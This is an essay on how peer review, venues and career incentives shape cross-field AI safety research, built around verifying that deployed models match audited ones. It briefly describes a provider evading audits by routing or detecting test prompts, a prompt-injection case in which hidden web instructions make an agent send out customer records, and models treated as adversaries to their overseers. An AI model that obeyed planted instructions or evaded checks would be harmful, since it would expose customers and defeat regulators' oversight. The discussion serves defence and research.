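# How publication, funding and credit affect work on cross-disciplinary AI safety problems

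## The problems that need several fields, and how researchers earn credit

AI safety is research on preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Much of it falls into three fields. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI security is research on protecting AI systems, and what depends on them, from deliberate attack. AI policy is research on the laws, institutions and standards that govern AI. Specialists in one field can answer many open questions by themselves, but a cross-field problem needs contributions from at least two of the three. For instance, a law that requires a company to test its model before release achieves little if nobody can tell whether the company later replaced the model.

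The scope of AI safety is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broad definition given above and find that people in the field often use a narrower one, centred on catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue that where the boundary is drawn affects what researchers read, whom they work with and how they judge each other's results, and that it has more influence once journals, funders and university departments adopt it. They base this argument on the sociology of academic disciplines in general and do not measure the effect in AI safety.

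### What each field counts as a good result

Alignment researchers mostly publish the way other machine-learning researchers do, and their typical good result is a measured improvement in a model. For example, a new training method might make a model give fewer harmful answers to a standard set of prompts. Readers want to know how large the effect is, how many models it holds for, and which older methods the new one beats. Some alignment work is purely theoretical and is judged by other standards. Good measurement methods also earn respect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for whether an online service runs the language model it advertises. The evaluation covers 16 models from ten families and measures how often the test wrongly flags an honest service and how often it catches a dishonest one.

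In AI security a result means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. A good result is an attack that works within those limits, or a defence that survives every attack they allow. Average performance counts for much less than in machine learning, because an attacker who fails 99 times can keep using the method that works on the hundredth try. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are in use, and found that fifteen of them rely on technology already in commercial production. When Ansari added adversaries, the favourable rating held only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium skill, and no mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A machine-learning reader might take the first result as the main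 finding, though a security reader would give more weight to how the mechanisms fare against adversaries.

A good result in AI policy is a sound argument about rules, since the field has no benchmark or attacker to test work against. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) is an example. A California law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Curl asks whether a company that adapts another developer's freely available model must count the computing used to train the original. If so, the law might cover Airbnb, which uses the Chinese model Qwen extensively but does not try to advance AI. If not, companies could build products near the frontier without being covered. Curl recommends counting all the computing but limiting the duty to companies with a substantial AI development business, and concedes that this limit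 is also ambiguous. The quality of such work depends on how well it interprets the law and predicts the effects of each interpretation.

### An example paper

Suppose that a security engineer, a machine-learning researcher and a lawyer write a paper together. They propose a way for a regulator to check that a deployed model is the one that passed its safety tests, without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds). Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) list this problem, almost word for word, as a research question in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They use "technical AI governance" to mean technical work that makes it possible to write, check or enforce rules for AI. They distinguish it from alignment because it does not aim directly at making systems safer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*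 (2025) rates a "proof of same model" as moderately feasible and one to four years away.

The regulator also exists. Since 2 August 2026, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists weights, source code and hosting infrastructure among the kinds of access the Commission may demand, provided that the access suits the aims of the evaluation. A method that doesn't need the weights would still be useful, because companies guard them closely, thieves may target a regulator that holds copies, and inspecting a copy in March doesn't show what the company's servers run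 in June.

The security part of the paper ties the test to the deployment, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version of it in *Attestable Audits*. The company loads its encrypted weights and the auditor loads the encrypted test into a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The test runs there, and the hardware signs a statement containing the result and a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends a prompt, the sealed environment compares the fingerprint of the model it has loaded with the logged one and stops if they differ. Everyone must still trust the hardware's maker. The prototype was also expensive, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics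 processor, though the team expects suitable hardware to narrow that gap greatly.

A fingerprint shows only whether two files are identical. Companies change their systems all the time, and Reuel and colleagues point out that the changes may come faster than the audits. Schnabl and colleagues had a version of this problem because their enclave had room only for a compressed copy of the model. The copy answered 51.4% of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Its rate of toxic answers was 2.4%, compared with 2.6%. The hardware can certify that the copy came from the original, but an alignment researcher needs to determine whether the original's safety results carry over to the copy, because that depends on how models behave.

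The other half of the machine-learning part is a check for cases where no sealed hardware exists and the regulator can only send prompts and read answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a statistical test. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the promised model answers prompt x with text y, and P_actual(y | x) the same probability for the service under test. If the provider is honest, the two are equal for every prompt, and the tester looks for evidence that they differ. Small changes are hard to detect this way. Cai and colleagues found that a type of classifier that had told different models apart about 98% of the time did no better than chance at telling four models from their own compressed versions. A dishonest provider can also make detection harder. It can send a share p of requests to the promised model and the rest to a cheaper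 one, whose answers have probability P_alt. Users then see the mixture p · P_spec + (1 − p) · P_alt, which becomes harder to distinguish from the promised model as p approaches 1. Or the provider can learn to recognise the tester's prompts and answer only those honestly.

The lawyer has to say what "the same model" means. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the law that Curl discusses, a developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The statute's definitions do not include that phrase, and large developers describe their own way of deciding when it applies. In Europe, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice promise to follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and another whenever certain conditions arise. Somebody must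 therefore decide whether compression, a new content filter or a week of further training legally makes a new model. The lawyer must also work out what proof a regulator may rely on and what follows when the check fails. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a cryptographic proof that a bank's credit scores come from its approved model. The auditor still works through the rest of a regulatory checklist before issuing a certificate.

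If any one part is missing, the other two lose most of their use. Security work alone produces a certificate that fails at every harmless update and has no legal consequence when it fails. A statistical test without a threat model catches only providers who don't try to hide. A legal duty to deploy the tested model depends on the company's word if no one can check which model it deployed.

Published work tends to stop at the borders between fields. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) offers a way to certify that a model update has made nothing worse, and a record that outsiders can recompute. It presents the record as the kind of log the EU AI Act envisages for high-risk systems, but leaves legal assessment out of scope. That is a reasonable choice for a technical paper, but it leaves the legal work to others. Ansari sees the same pattern across research on governing models in use: computer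 scientists treat governance as an engineering problem, policy scholars treat the technology as a black box, and the two groups fail to engage with each other's arguments. This is one researcher's reading of the literature and is not based on a count of papers.

### From paper to post

Academic researchers usually earn credit from a paper rather than money, and they later use that credit to get grants and jobs. This works much the same way across the sciences, not just in AI safety.

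To earn credit, a researcher first submits a paper to a venue, meaning a conference, journal or archive that publishes research. Conference organisers and journal editors check basics such as length, format and subject before sending a paper to reviewers, and rejecting it at this stage is called desk rejection. The remaining papers go to a few reviewers, usually unpaid researchers who work on related subjects, and the venue decides whether to publish largely on the basis of their reports. After publication, other researchers may cite the paper, and people who have no time to read it will use its citation count as a rough sign of its worth. Funders consider the author's publications when they award grants, and hiring committees consider publications, citations and grants when they fill a post. A post brings students and time, which lead to more papers.

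Fields differ over which venues count. In most sciences, journal articles are the permanent record and conferences are for talks. Computer scientists, including those in machine learning and security, publish their best work at conferences, mainly for speed. A journal can take a year or more to decide on a paper, while a conference has a fixed deadline and decides within a few months, which matters when results go out of date quickly. Because many papers arrive at the same deadline, organisers can also recruit their authors to review one another's work. The drawbacks are haste and page limits that leave little room for anything outside the main result.

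Law relies on journals because legal arguments need to be long. An article may run to tens of thousands of words, with a footnote for nearly every statement about a statute or case, and it can stay useful as long as the law it analyses stands. In the United States, students edit most of the leading law reviews and choose the articles, often without outside reviewers, and few of these students could check a cryptographic protocol.

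The position paper falls between the two traditions, since it argues for what should be done instead of reporting a new result. If the lawyer submitted the legal part of the example paper on its own to a machine-learning conference, it would be a position paper, and its chances would depend on whether the conference's rules allow them.

It is harder to choose a venue for the whole paper. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference would probably ask for more models and stronger comparisons, and wonder why several pages cover European law. Security reviewers would want to know what happens if the hardware maker helps the cheater, and might treat the law as background. A law review's editors would have to take both technical parts on trust. Three separate papers would each have a natural audience, but none would contain the whole method.

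A general claim drawn from cases like this is that cross-field problems go unsolved because people from a single field judge the work at every step from submission to hiring, and a paper split between fields loses something each time. Even small losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the split reduces a paper's chances by a tenth with each of four groups: reviewers, readers who might cite it, funders and a hiring committee. The paper keeps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, of its expected reward, so about a third is lost even though no single judge was especially harsh. Researchers who expect this would choose other topics.

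The claim could be false. Reviewers may like an unfamiliar combination of fields, and a paper with three audiences may be cited by all of them. The losses may also not compound. If a hiring committee sees a famous conference on a candidate's publication list and asks nothing further, the paper was at a disadvantage only at review. Many people who work on AI safety have jobs in companies, charities and government institutes, where a career may depend much less on publications. Some cross-field work does get done. For example, a paper by Reuel and colleagues has more than thirty authors from universities, policy institutes and companies.

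The claim could also be half right. Judges might mark split papers down, but the papers might be missing for some other reason. The example paper needs a company willing to open its servers, money for special hardware, months of a lawyer's time and a regulator who wants the result. If researchers lack these, kinder reviewers would change very little. Evidence for the claim therefore has to show both that single-field judges penalise such work and that researchers avoid it for that reason.

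## How much AI safety research crosses fields, and which problems lack authors

If single-field judging discourages cross-field work, papers that combine alignment, AI security and AI policy should be rare, and some problems that need all three should have very few authors. No one seems to have counted such papers directly. The closest evidence comes from two studies of the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned with the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems.

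### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started from 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language technology in general, and three specialise in ethics or safety. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "AI governance". They then used a language model to screen the title and abstract of every paper that matched a term, and discarded those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

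A paper that matches s safety terms and e ethics terms scores s / (s + e). Papers that score 1 are labeled pure safety, those that score 0 are labeled pure ethics, and the rest are labeled mixed. On this measure, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and 609, or 9.5%, were mixed.

The 9.5% figure depends on the word lists. "Testing" and "validation" are both safety terms, so a paper on fair hiring that mentions validation can be counted as mixed even if it contains no safety research. A paper that combines the two subjects in words missing from the lists is counted as pure. When Roytburg and Miller tried the terms on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the terms caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false alarm rates of 41% and 56%. They used the language model to address this, and two annotators agreed with its decisions on 109 and 113 of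 120 papers. However, that check covered only whether a paper belonged in the collection, so the mixed label still depends on the terms alone.

To measure how divided researchers are, Roytburg and Miller built a network that links any two authors who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join authors from the same research community. For example, a network might have three safety authors (A, B and C) and three ethics authors (D, E and F). A, B and C have all written with one another, D has written with E, E has written with F, and C has written with D. Five of the six links are within a community, so the network's homophily is 5/6, or 83%. Of the four links that involve a safety author, three are within safety (75%), and of the three that involve an ethics author, two are within ethics (67%).

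The real network has almost the same proportions, at 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. If people chose their co-authors without regard to field, only about half the links in such a network would stay within a community, so the preference for co-authors from the same community is strong. But the overall figure tells us little about the people who do cross over. Roytburg and Miller kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of these had a mixed record. The three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if every author in the network is counted as either safety or ethics. So the calculation seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one side.

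The abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, but the underlying result is about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author, much as C and D lie on every such path in the six-person network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random but kept the links unchanged, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, which would be true even without a divide between the fields.

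The separation looks milder by another of their measures. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers can do so, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to each other.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted online without peer review) because these may not represent the community and often duplicate conference papers. Both reasons are sensible, but a good deal of AI safety research appears only as preprints or blog posts. The omission also makes the study less informative about incentives, because a mixed paper that every conference rejected is missing from the count, just like one that nobody wrote. A low count could therefore reflect reviewers' decisions or authors' choices.

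Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) included preprints among the 3,555 papers they studied in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 were on AI safety, some peer-reviewed and some from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The researchers used a language model to give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it integrates the concerns of both fields. Full text was available to the model for all but 19 papers. Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes of engagement.

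| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement covers 95.4% of the papers, but this sounds worse than it is because the scoring includes every paper that simply keeps to its own subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the mode as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper that proves a theorem about how agents explore their surroundings has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. The small counts are approximate. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and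 changed some of their scores.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared themes among the 163 papers not classed as disengaged. Only six addressed the collective safety of many AI systems, such as the risk that agents built from the same components will fail together. Public oversight appeared in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side and one of the 21 from the ethics side. These counts cover only the 163 papers, not the whole collection, in which safety researchers also study collusion between agents. The study's closest finding to one about security is that none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness against adversaries, which a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

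### No count of alignment, security and policy

Both studies measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, so their numbers do not apply to the divide between alignment, AI security and AI policy. Roytburg and Miller list "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as safety terms, along with "reward hacking", so a paper that joins security to alignment counts as pure safety. They list "AI regulation" as an ethics term, so a paper that joins alignment to regulation counts as mixed, as does one that joins alignment to racial bias. They also instructed the language model to reject papers about protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats, which might well have excluded a paper on checking deployed models with sealed hardware. The sample of twelve conferences includes no law journals and none of the large general security conferences.

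A LessWrong post from March 2026, *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, describes a database that looks more promising. The poster, a newcomer to the field, asked the AI model Claude to find AI safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. The poster then collected about 8,000 papers that cite at least three of these and had Claude read, summarise and tag the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. But the post gives no counts by topic, and its method probably misses a lot of policy work, since a law review article is unlikely to cite three papers from a list that began with technical research. The poster says the selection leans towards the starting papers and under-represents papers outside the main preprint archive.

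Counts made within AI security have the reverse problem. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in 37 overviews of the field and may miss alignment and governance, a limitation noted in the paper. Someone could sort Roytburg and Miller's terms into alignment, security and policy and relabel their papers, but the result would mean little unless the collection also included security conferences and law journals.

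### Three problems and a baseline

Without a count, one can instead pick problems that plainly need several fields and see who has worked on them. The catalogue by Reuel and colleagues is a useful baseline because it records what seemed open in 2024. It lists about a hundred example questions and has a guide that matches the problems to seven kinds of reader, including cryptographers, hardware engineers and statisticians. The catalogue covers only technical work, so lawyers are not among the seven, but Reuel and colleagues call for expertise in law, political science, ethics and economics in their conclusion.

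When few papers address a problem, it is hard to know how many people work on it. Perhaps nobody does, or perhaps a handful do and their papers are scattered. Companies and governments may also have teams that work on it and publish nothing. A search of published papers can show whether few or many people publish on a problem, but not whether a problem without papers has been abandoned or is being worked on in private.

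#### Checking remotely which model is deployed

The example paper addresses question 63 in the catalogue, which is how to check that a company is running the model that passed its tests. Answering it requires the skills of all three of the paper's authors.

The security part has advanced the most since 2024. Reuel and colleagues had only sketched the sealed-hardware method, and in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues, four computer scientists at Cambridge, built a prototype. It keeps the weights hidden from the auditor, which also addresses one of the concerns in the catalogue. However, a user may still be able to extract information about the weights by sending many prompts. The graphics processors that could make the method cheaper also could not yet spread one protected model across several chips, which the largest models need.

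Tests that only send prompts and read answers have attracted more authors, partly because anyone with an account can run them. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which Gao and colleagues found that a third of the services they audited for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. When Cai and colleagues at Berkeley tried Gao's statistical test on compressed copies of smaller models, it detected the swap less than 20% of the time. A stronger test uses the probabilities that some services report for each word, but in March 2025 several large providers, including Anthropic, did not release any. *One Token Is Enough* identifies models without these probabilities, using the distribution of their one-token answers, such as the numbers they give most often when asked for a random one. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) instead uses signals such as how a service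 splits text into tokens, and checks the method on ten releases whose makers were already known.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate of how much research exists on what the team calls service integrity, meaning that customers get the model they were promised and pay the right price for it. The Peking University team classified 120 security studies of AI models that companies offer as online services, and seven concerned service integrity. The team ran extra searches on this topic, so poor searching probably doesn't explain the low number. By comparison, 53 of the studies were about making models keep to their rules, even though the team included only a sample of that much larger literature.

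Their definition also shows where the technical work runs out. Let M\* be the promised model and S the service that actually answers. For every prompt x in the customer's normal use, the definition requires

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε,

where D measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are and ε is the largest difference allowed. Somebody has to choose D and ε, and that choice amounts to a decision about what "the same model" means.

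Technical papers have been deciding on their own which changes to a model count as a substitution, and they disagree. Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed compressed copy as one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), in which a trusted auditor checks models for customers or regulators, defines identity by model family and size. It treats a copy with changed numerical precision, the usual way of compressing a model, as a variant of the same model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that an outside body such as an audit authority compare the running system with a public list of approved fingerprints, so that any alteration counts as a difference. *CertClaim* (2026) points out a drawback of strictness in existing tests, which compare a service with one reference configuration and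 so make an honest provider that changes its settings look like a cheat.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request. They also found that none of the ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider works unless the provider cooperates. The law could require that cooperation. The European Commission's powers to inspect general-purpose models may partly achieve this, but customers can't use those powers.

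Remote checking therefore has authors, and their number grows each year, but nearly all are computer scientists. Legal work is in short supply. Engineers may also be doing more than appears in the papers. Schnabl and colleagues compare the openness of their design to that of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a commercial system built by engineers whose careers don't depend on conference papers.

#### Protecting and hearing outsiders who find flaws

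People outside AI companies regularly find ways to make models reveal private data or give dangerous instructions. They may break the company's terms of service in doing so, and may not know whom to tell. Solving these problems requires a lawyer to work out what legal protection is possible, a security specialist who knows how software companies handle vulnerability reports, and a machine-learning researcher, because AI flaws differ from ordinary bugs. A model may give a harmful answer to only one prompt in fifty, and it can be hard to say whether that is a flaw, how to reproduce it, or when it has been fixed.

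Reuel and colleagues discussed outside access to models in 2024, mostly as a technical matter. They asked how much an auditor can learn without seeing the weights, and how to give more access without making the models easier to steal. They acknowledged that legal routes also exist but left those to others.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms of service and account suspensions discourage honest safety research along with misuse. They proposed that companies make two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting independent reviewers vet them or by giving them a fair appeal. The second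 commitment matters because a researcher whose account is closed cannot continue, even if the company doesn't sue.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) followed with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, written with specialists in software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. They asked for a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept a wide range of reports, and a way to pass each report on to everyone it affects. The last matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often defeats a competitor's as well, and an ordinary bug report to the first company leaves the others exposed.

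These papers are evidence that some people do write across the three fields. The first has more than twenty authors and the second more than thirty, from universities including MIT, Stanford and Princeton and from outside academia. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, published both as position papers.

Work that would test the proposals is harder to find. Neither paper measures whether a safe harbour leads to more reports or better ones, or whether it also protects people with bad intentions. A company's promise not to sue does not bind a prosecutor, or another company whose model has the same flaw. A full solution therefore needs legislation or a joint agreement, and the details would differ by country. Someone also has to run the exchange through which companies share reports, and decide how long to keep a flaw secret when it affects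 models that anyone can download and nobody can recall. Some of these questions would make good research papers. Others call for institutional work, which produces few papers even when it succeeds, so a lack of publications on them is weak evidence of a lack of effort.

#### Investigating incidents across companies

Suppose one company sells an AI agent that uses a second company's model and runs on a third company's servers. Hidden instructions on a web page cause the agent to send out a customer's records. The model's developer knows which version was running, the agent's maker knows what instructions and permissions it had, and the server company may hold the logs. An investigator needs all this evidence, but the companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep it from one another.

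Such an investigation needs security skills to preserve the evidence and trace the attack, and knowledge of model behaviour to judge whether better training would have prevented it. It also needs legal authority to demand records, and rules on personal data, trade secrets and how a company's admissions may later be used. In their guide, Reuel and colleagues put incident reporting under a heading they recommend only to applied machine-learning researchers.

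The 2024 catalogue described two public databases of AI incidents, one run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the other by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. Both relied on news articles, so they missed incidents that never became public and usually lacked the facts an investigator would most want about the rest, such as which model was involved and which safeguards were switched on. In other chapters, its authors wrote that they knew of no provider that had made its records of user conversations widely available, and that it was unclear whether a model's developer or the company that built a product on it should have to supply them. Companies also replaced old versions of their models without notice, so an investigator might be unable to run the version that failed.

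*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society, draws on the study of accidents in other complex systems. It sorts possible causes into those in the system, in its surroundings and in the agent's reasoning, and lists the logs and documents that developers should keep and give to investigators. This answers part of the 2024 question about technical information. The framework does not settle who would investigate or what would oblige several companies to cooperate with them.

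Two laws have since created part of the reporting system. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, and the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Both laws put the duty on the model's developer. In the example of the tricked agent, the developer may know least about what happened, and if each company filed its own report, someone would still have to combine them.

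Little academic research would help that person. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies. Only seven looked at more than one layer of an AI service, and none examined how protections at different layers work together. Five dealt with accountability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who looked at the border between AI safety and AI ethics, noted that ethics papers that bridge the two fields rarely address the questions about auditing and incident reporting found in safety papers.

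This problem has the fewest published authors of the three, and its publications are also the worst guide to how much work is being done. Companies investigate failures of their own systems because they have to fix them, and the reports that regulators now receive are largely confidential, so much of the single-company work may be in files that outsiders cannot read. But no company can alone carry out an investigation across companies, and a university has no power to demand the evidence. A researcher who wanted to write about such an investigation would need the companies' consent or a regulator's invitation before the opinions of reviewers or hiring committees mattered.

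## What conferences and archives accept

Most conferences forbid authors to have the same paper under review elsewhere, so a team with a finished paper usually has to choose one venue at a time. Each venue has a scope rule, a statement of which subjects and kinds of contribution it will consider. The example paper, on checking that a deployed model is the one that passed its tests, combines a security method, a study of model behaviour and a legal analysis. Each of the leading conferences would accept some of these parts, but which ones would vary.

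### Security conferences

USENIX Security is one of the four major computer security conferences. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the August 2027 meeting classes papers without a clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems as out of scope, and the chairs may reject them without full review.

Papers on the security of machine learning must meet further conditions. USENIX describes the conference as "a systems security venue", so a machine-learning paper has to matter to people who protect working software, hardware and networks. The organisers desk-reject papers they consider out of scope. Authors must also supply a threat model that covers who the attackers are, which parts of the system they can reach, how generally the attack applies and how practical it is.

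The security part of the example paper can meet all four demands. The attacker is a company that passes an audit with one model and then serves its customers a cheaper one. The company controls the software that loads the weights and routes the prompts, but not the inside of the sealed processor. The attack applies to any model that customers reach over the internet, and it is practical because the company only has to send requests elsewhere.

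The study of model behaviour would have more trouble being accepted. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress a model to fit their sealed hardware, and a regulator would want to know whether such a change makes a model less safe. But USENIX accepts work on robustness only if an adversary deliberately tries to affect the system's performance, and nobody attacked that model. It excludes robustness to noisy data, for example. A paper showing that routine compression makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests would therefore be out of scope, however many people used the model. The same measurements could qualify if the paper also showed that a company can deliberately choose a compression method that weakens refusals and still passes the audit.

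This excludes much alignment research, because many of the failures that alignment researchers study arise in training, without an outside attacker. Some of these researchers treat the model itself as a possible adversary that might try to get around its overseers. The conference's wording is unclear on whether such a model counts as an adversary, so the chairs would have to decide.

Policy work is eligible at USENIX, where one of the eleven topic headings, "Human Aspects", includes "Security and privacy policy and/or ethics". The list of topics isn't exhaustive. A study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws would probably qualify. An analysis of what "substantially modified" means in California's statute probably wouldn't qualify by itself, because it has no clear application to the security of a computing system. A paper that combined this legal analysis with hardware and experiments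 would have to fit all three into 13 pages.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another of the four, has a similar scope. IEEE's list of topics for 2026 includes four on machine learning, all concerned with attacks or with security and privacy properties. It also includes "Security and privacy policies", which may invite less legal work than it seems to, since in computer security a policy can be a rule about who may open which file. ACM ASIACCS, a smaller conference, is stricter. Its *Call for Papers* for 2027 discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning.

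USENIX and IEEE both accept papers that systematise existing knowledge, if they do more than summarise it. IEEE judges these papers on how well they treat existing work and on their value to the community, and doesn't require new results. This format could suit a team that wants to bring together scattered research on a cross-disciplinary problem, if the problem clearly involves security.

Choosing the wrong venue can delay a paper by most of a year. The first round for USENIX Security '27 had a submission deadline of 25 August 2026, with early rejections on 6 October and final decisions on 3 December. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, took papers until 3 November. A team that received an early rejection from USENIX could still have submitted there, but a team rejected in December had missed that deadline and could not enter the second USENIX round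 either. At the IEEE symposium, rejected authors must wait a year from their original submission before resubmitting, even if they have completely rewritten the paper, unless its intellectual contribution has changed.

### Machine-learning conferences

The large machine-learning conferences accept a broader range of subjects and don't require papers to involve an attacker. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* includes "Socio-technical aspects of AI" among its topics and welcomes interdisciplinary work that fits no existing category. ICLR 2027 accepts papers from all areas of machine learning and lists safety and privacy under societal considerations. Neither conference lists law or regulation as a topic, but neither list is exhaustive. The compression study would be eligible at either conference.

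The example paper might still be hard to get accepted as a whole, because authors have to present one main contribution. NeurIPS (2026) introduced five types for its main track: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, and negative results. Reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret the criteria differently for each. "Use-inspired" fits the example paper best, since it covers approaches designed for a specific real-world application, often with help from experts in that area. NeurIPS illustrates this type with two papers, one that estimates forest height and one that imitates a climate model. In both, knowledge of the application leads to a better machine-learning method, which the authors then test. A regulator's needs could play the same role, but the legal analysis would then motivate the paper rather than be one of its results.

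The statistical test for swapped models could instead go to the NeurIPS track on evaluations and datasets, which is for work that improves how people evaluate AI systems. The legal argument could go to the position paper track. But the organisers desk-reject identical or highly similar papers sent to more than one track, and authors cannot change track after submission. The team would therefore have to decide in May which part of its paper matters most.

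A newer ICLR rule, set out in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, limits authors to one paper on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer for the conference. The organisers say it affects people who have never published at a major conference on AI or a closely related subject such as robotics. That could include a security professor with dozens of papers at security conferences. The example team would probably avoid the limit because its machine-learning researcher would qualify, but a security engineer and a lawyer working without one could submit only one paper. The organisers acknowledge that the rule may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers.

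About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. These figures do not separate interdisciplinary teams from students or people submitting AI-written text, so they do not measure how cross-field papers fared.

### Attacks and defences

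A conference's published papers can show preferences that aren't stated in its scope rule. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang examined 16 survey papers on AI security and sorted the works they cite by main contribution. A paper counted as an attack if it found or improved a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it prevented or detected this. The cited works from security venues included 189 attacks and 90 defences, or 2.10 attacks per defence. Those from AI venues included 332 attacks and 297 defences, or 1.12 attacks per defence.

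All four major security conferences had more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had slightly fewer attack papers than defence papers, with ratios between 0.82 and 0.95. Three computer-vision conferences, which also count as AI venues, had ratios from 4.64 to 17, so the division is not simply between security and AI.

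Zhang argues that reviewers hold defences to a higher standard than attacks. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system much slower or less useful. If that is right, the example paper is at a disadvantage at a security conference even when it is in scope, because it proposes a defence.

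The citation counts only partly support this explanation, because they depend on which subjects the 16 surveys cover, and two surveys supplied a large share of the citations. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the surveys cited 787 attacks and 563 defences. One survey, on attacks against models whose inner workings are hidden, supplied 172 of the attacks. Without it, the ratio of attacks to defences would fall from 1.40 to 1.10. Another, on methods that mathematically guarantee a model's robustness, supplied 162 of the defences. Many of those methods come from machine-learning conferences, so that survey may explain much of the balance at AI venues.

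Citations also don't show what authors submitted. If USENIX Security receives three or four attack papers for every defence paper and accepts both at the same rate, its reviewers have no preference, and the imbalance comes from what authors submit. Companies may also build defences without publishing them. Zhang excluded surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution, and some cross-field papers would fall into those groups. A fairer test would compare acceptance rates for attack and defence papers of similar quality, which requires records of rejected papers.

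### Splitting, cutting and recasting

A team whose paper fits no single venue can split it, drop part of it or recast the work as an attack. Nobody seems to have counted how often cross-field teams do each, but the drawbacks are fairly easy to see from the venues' scope rules.

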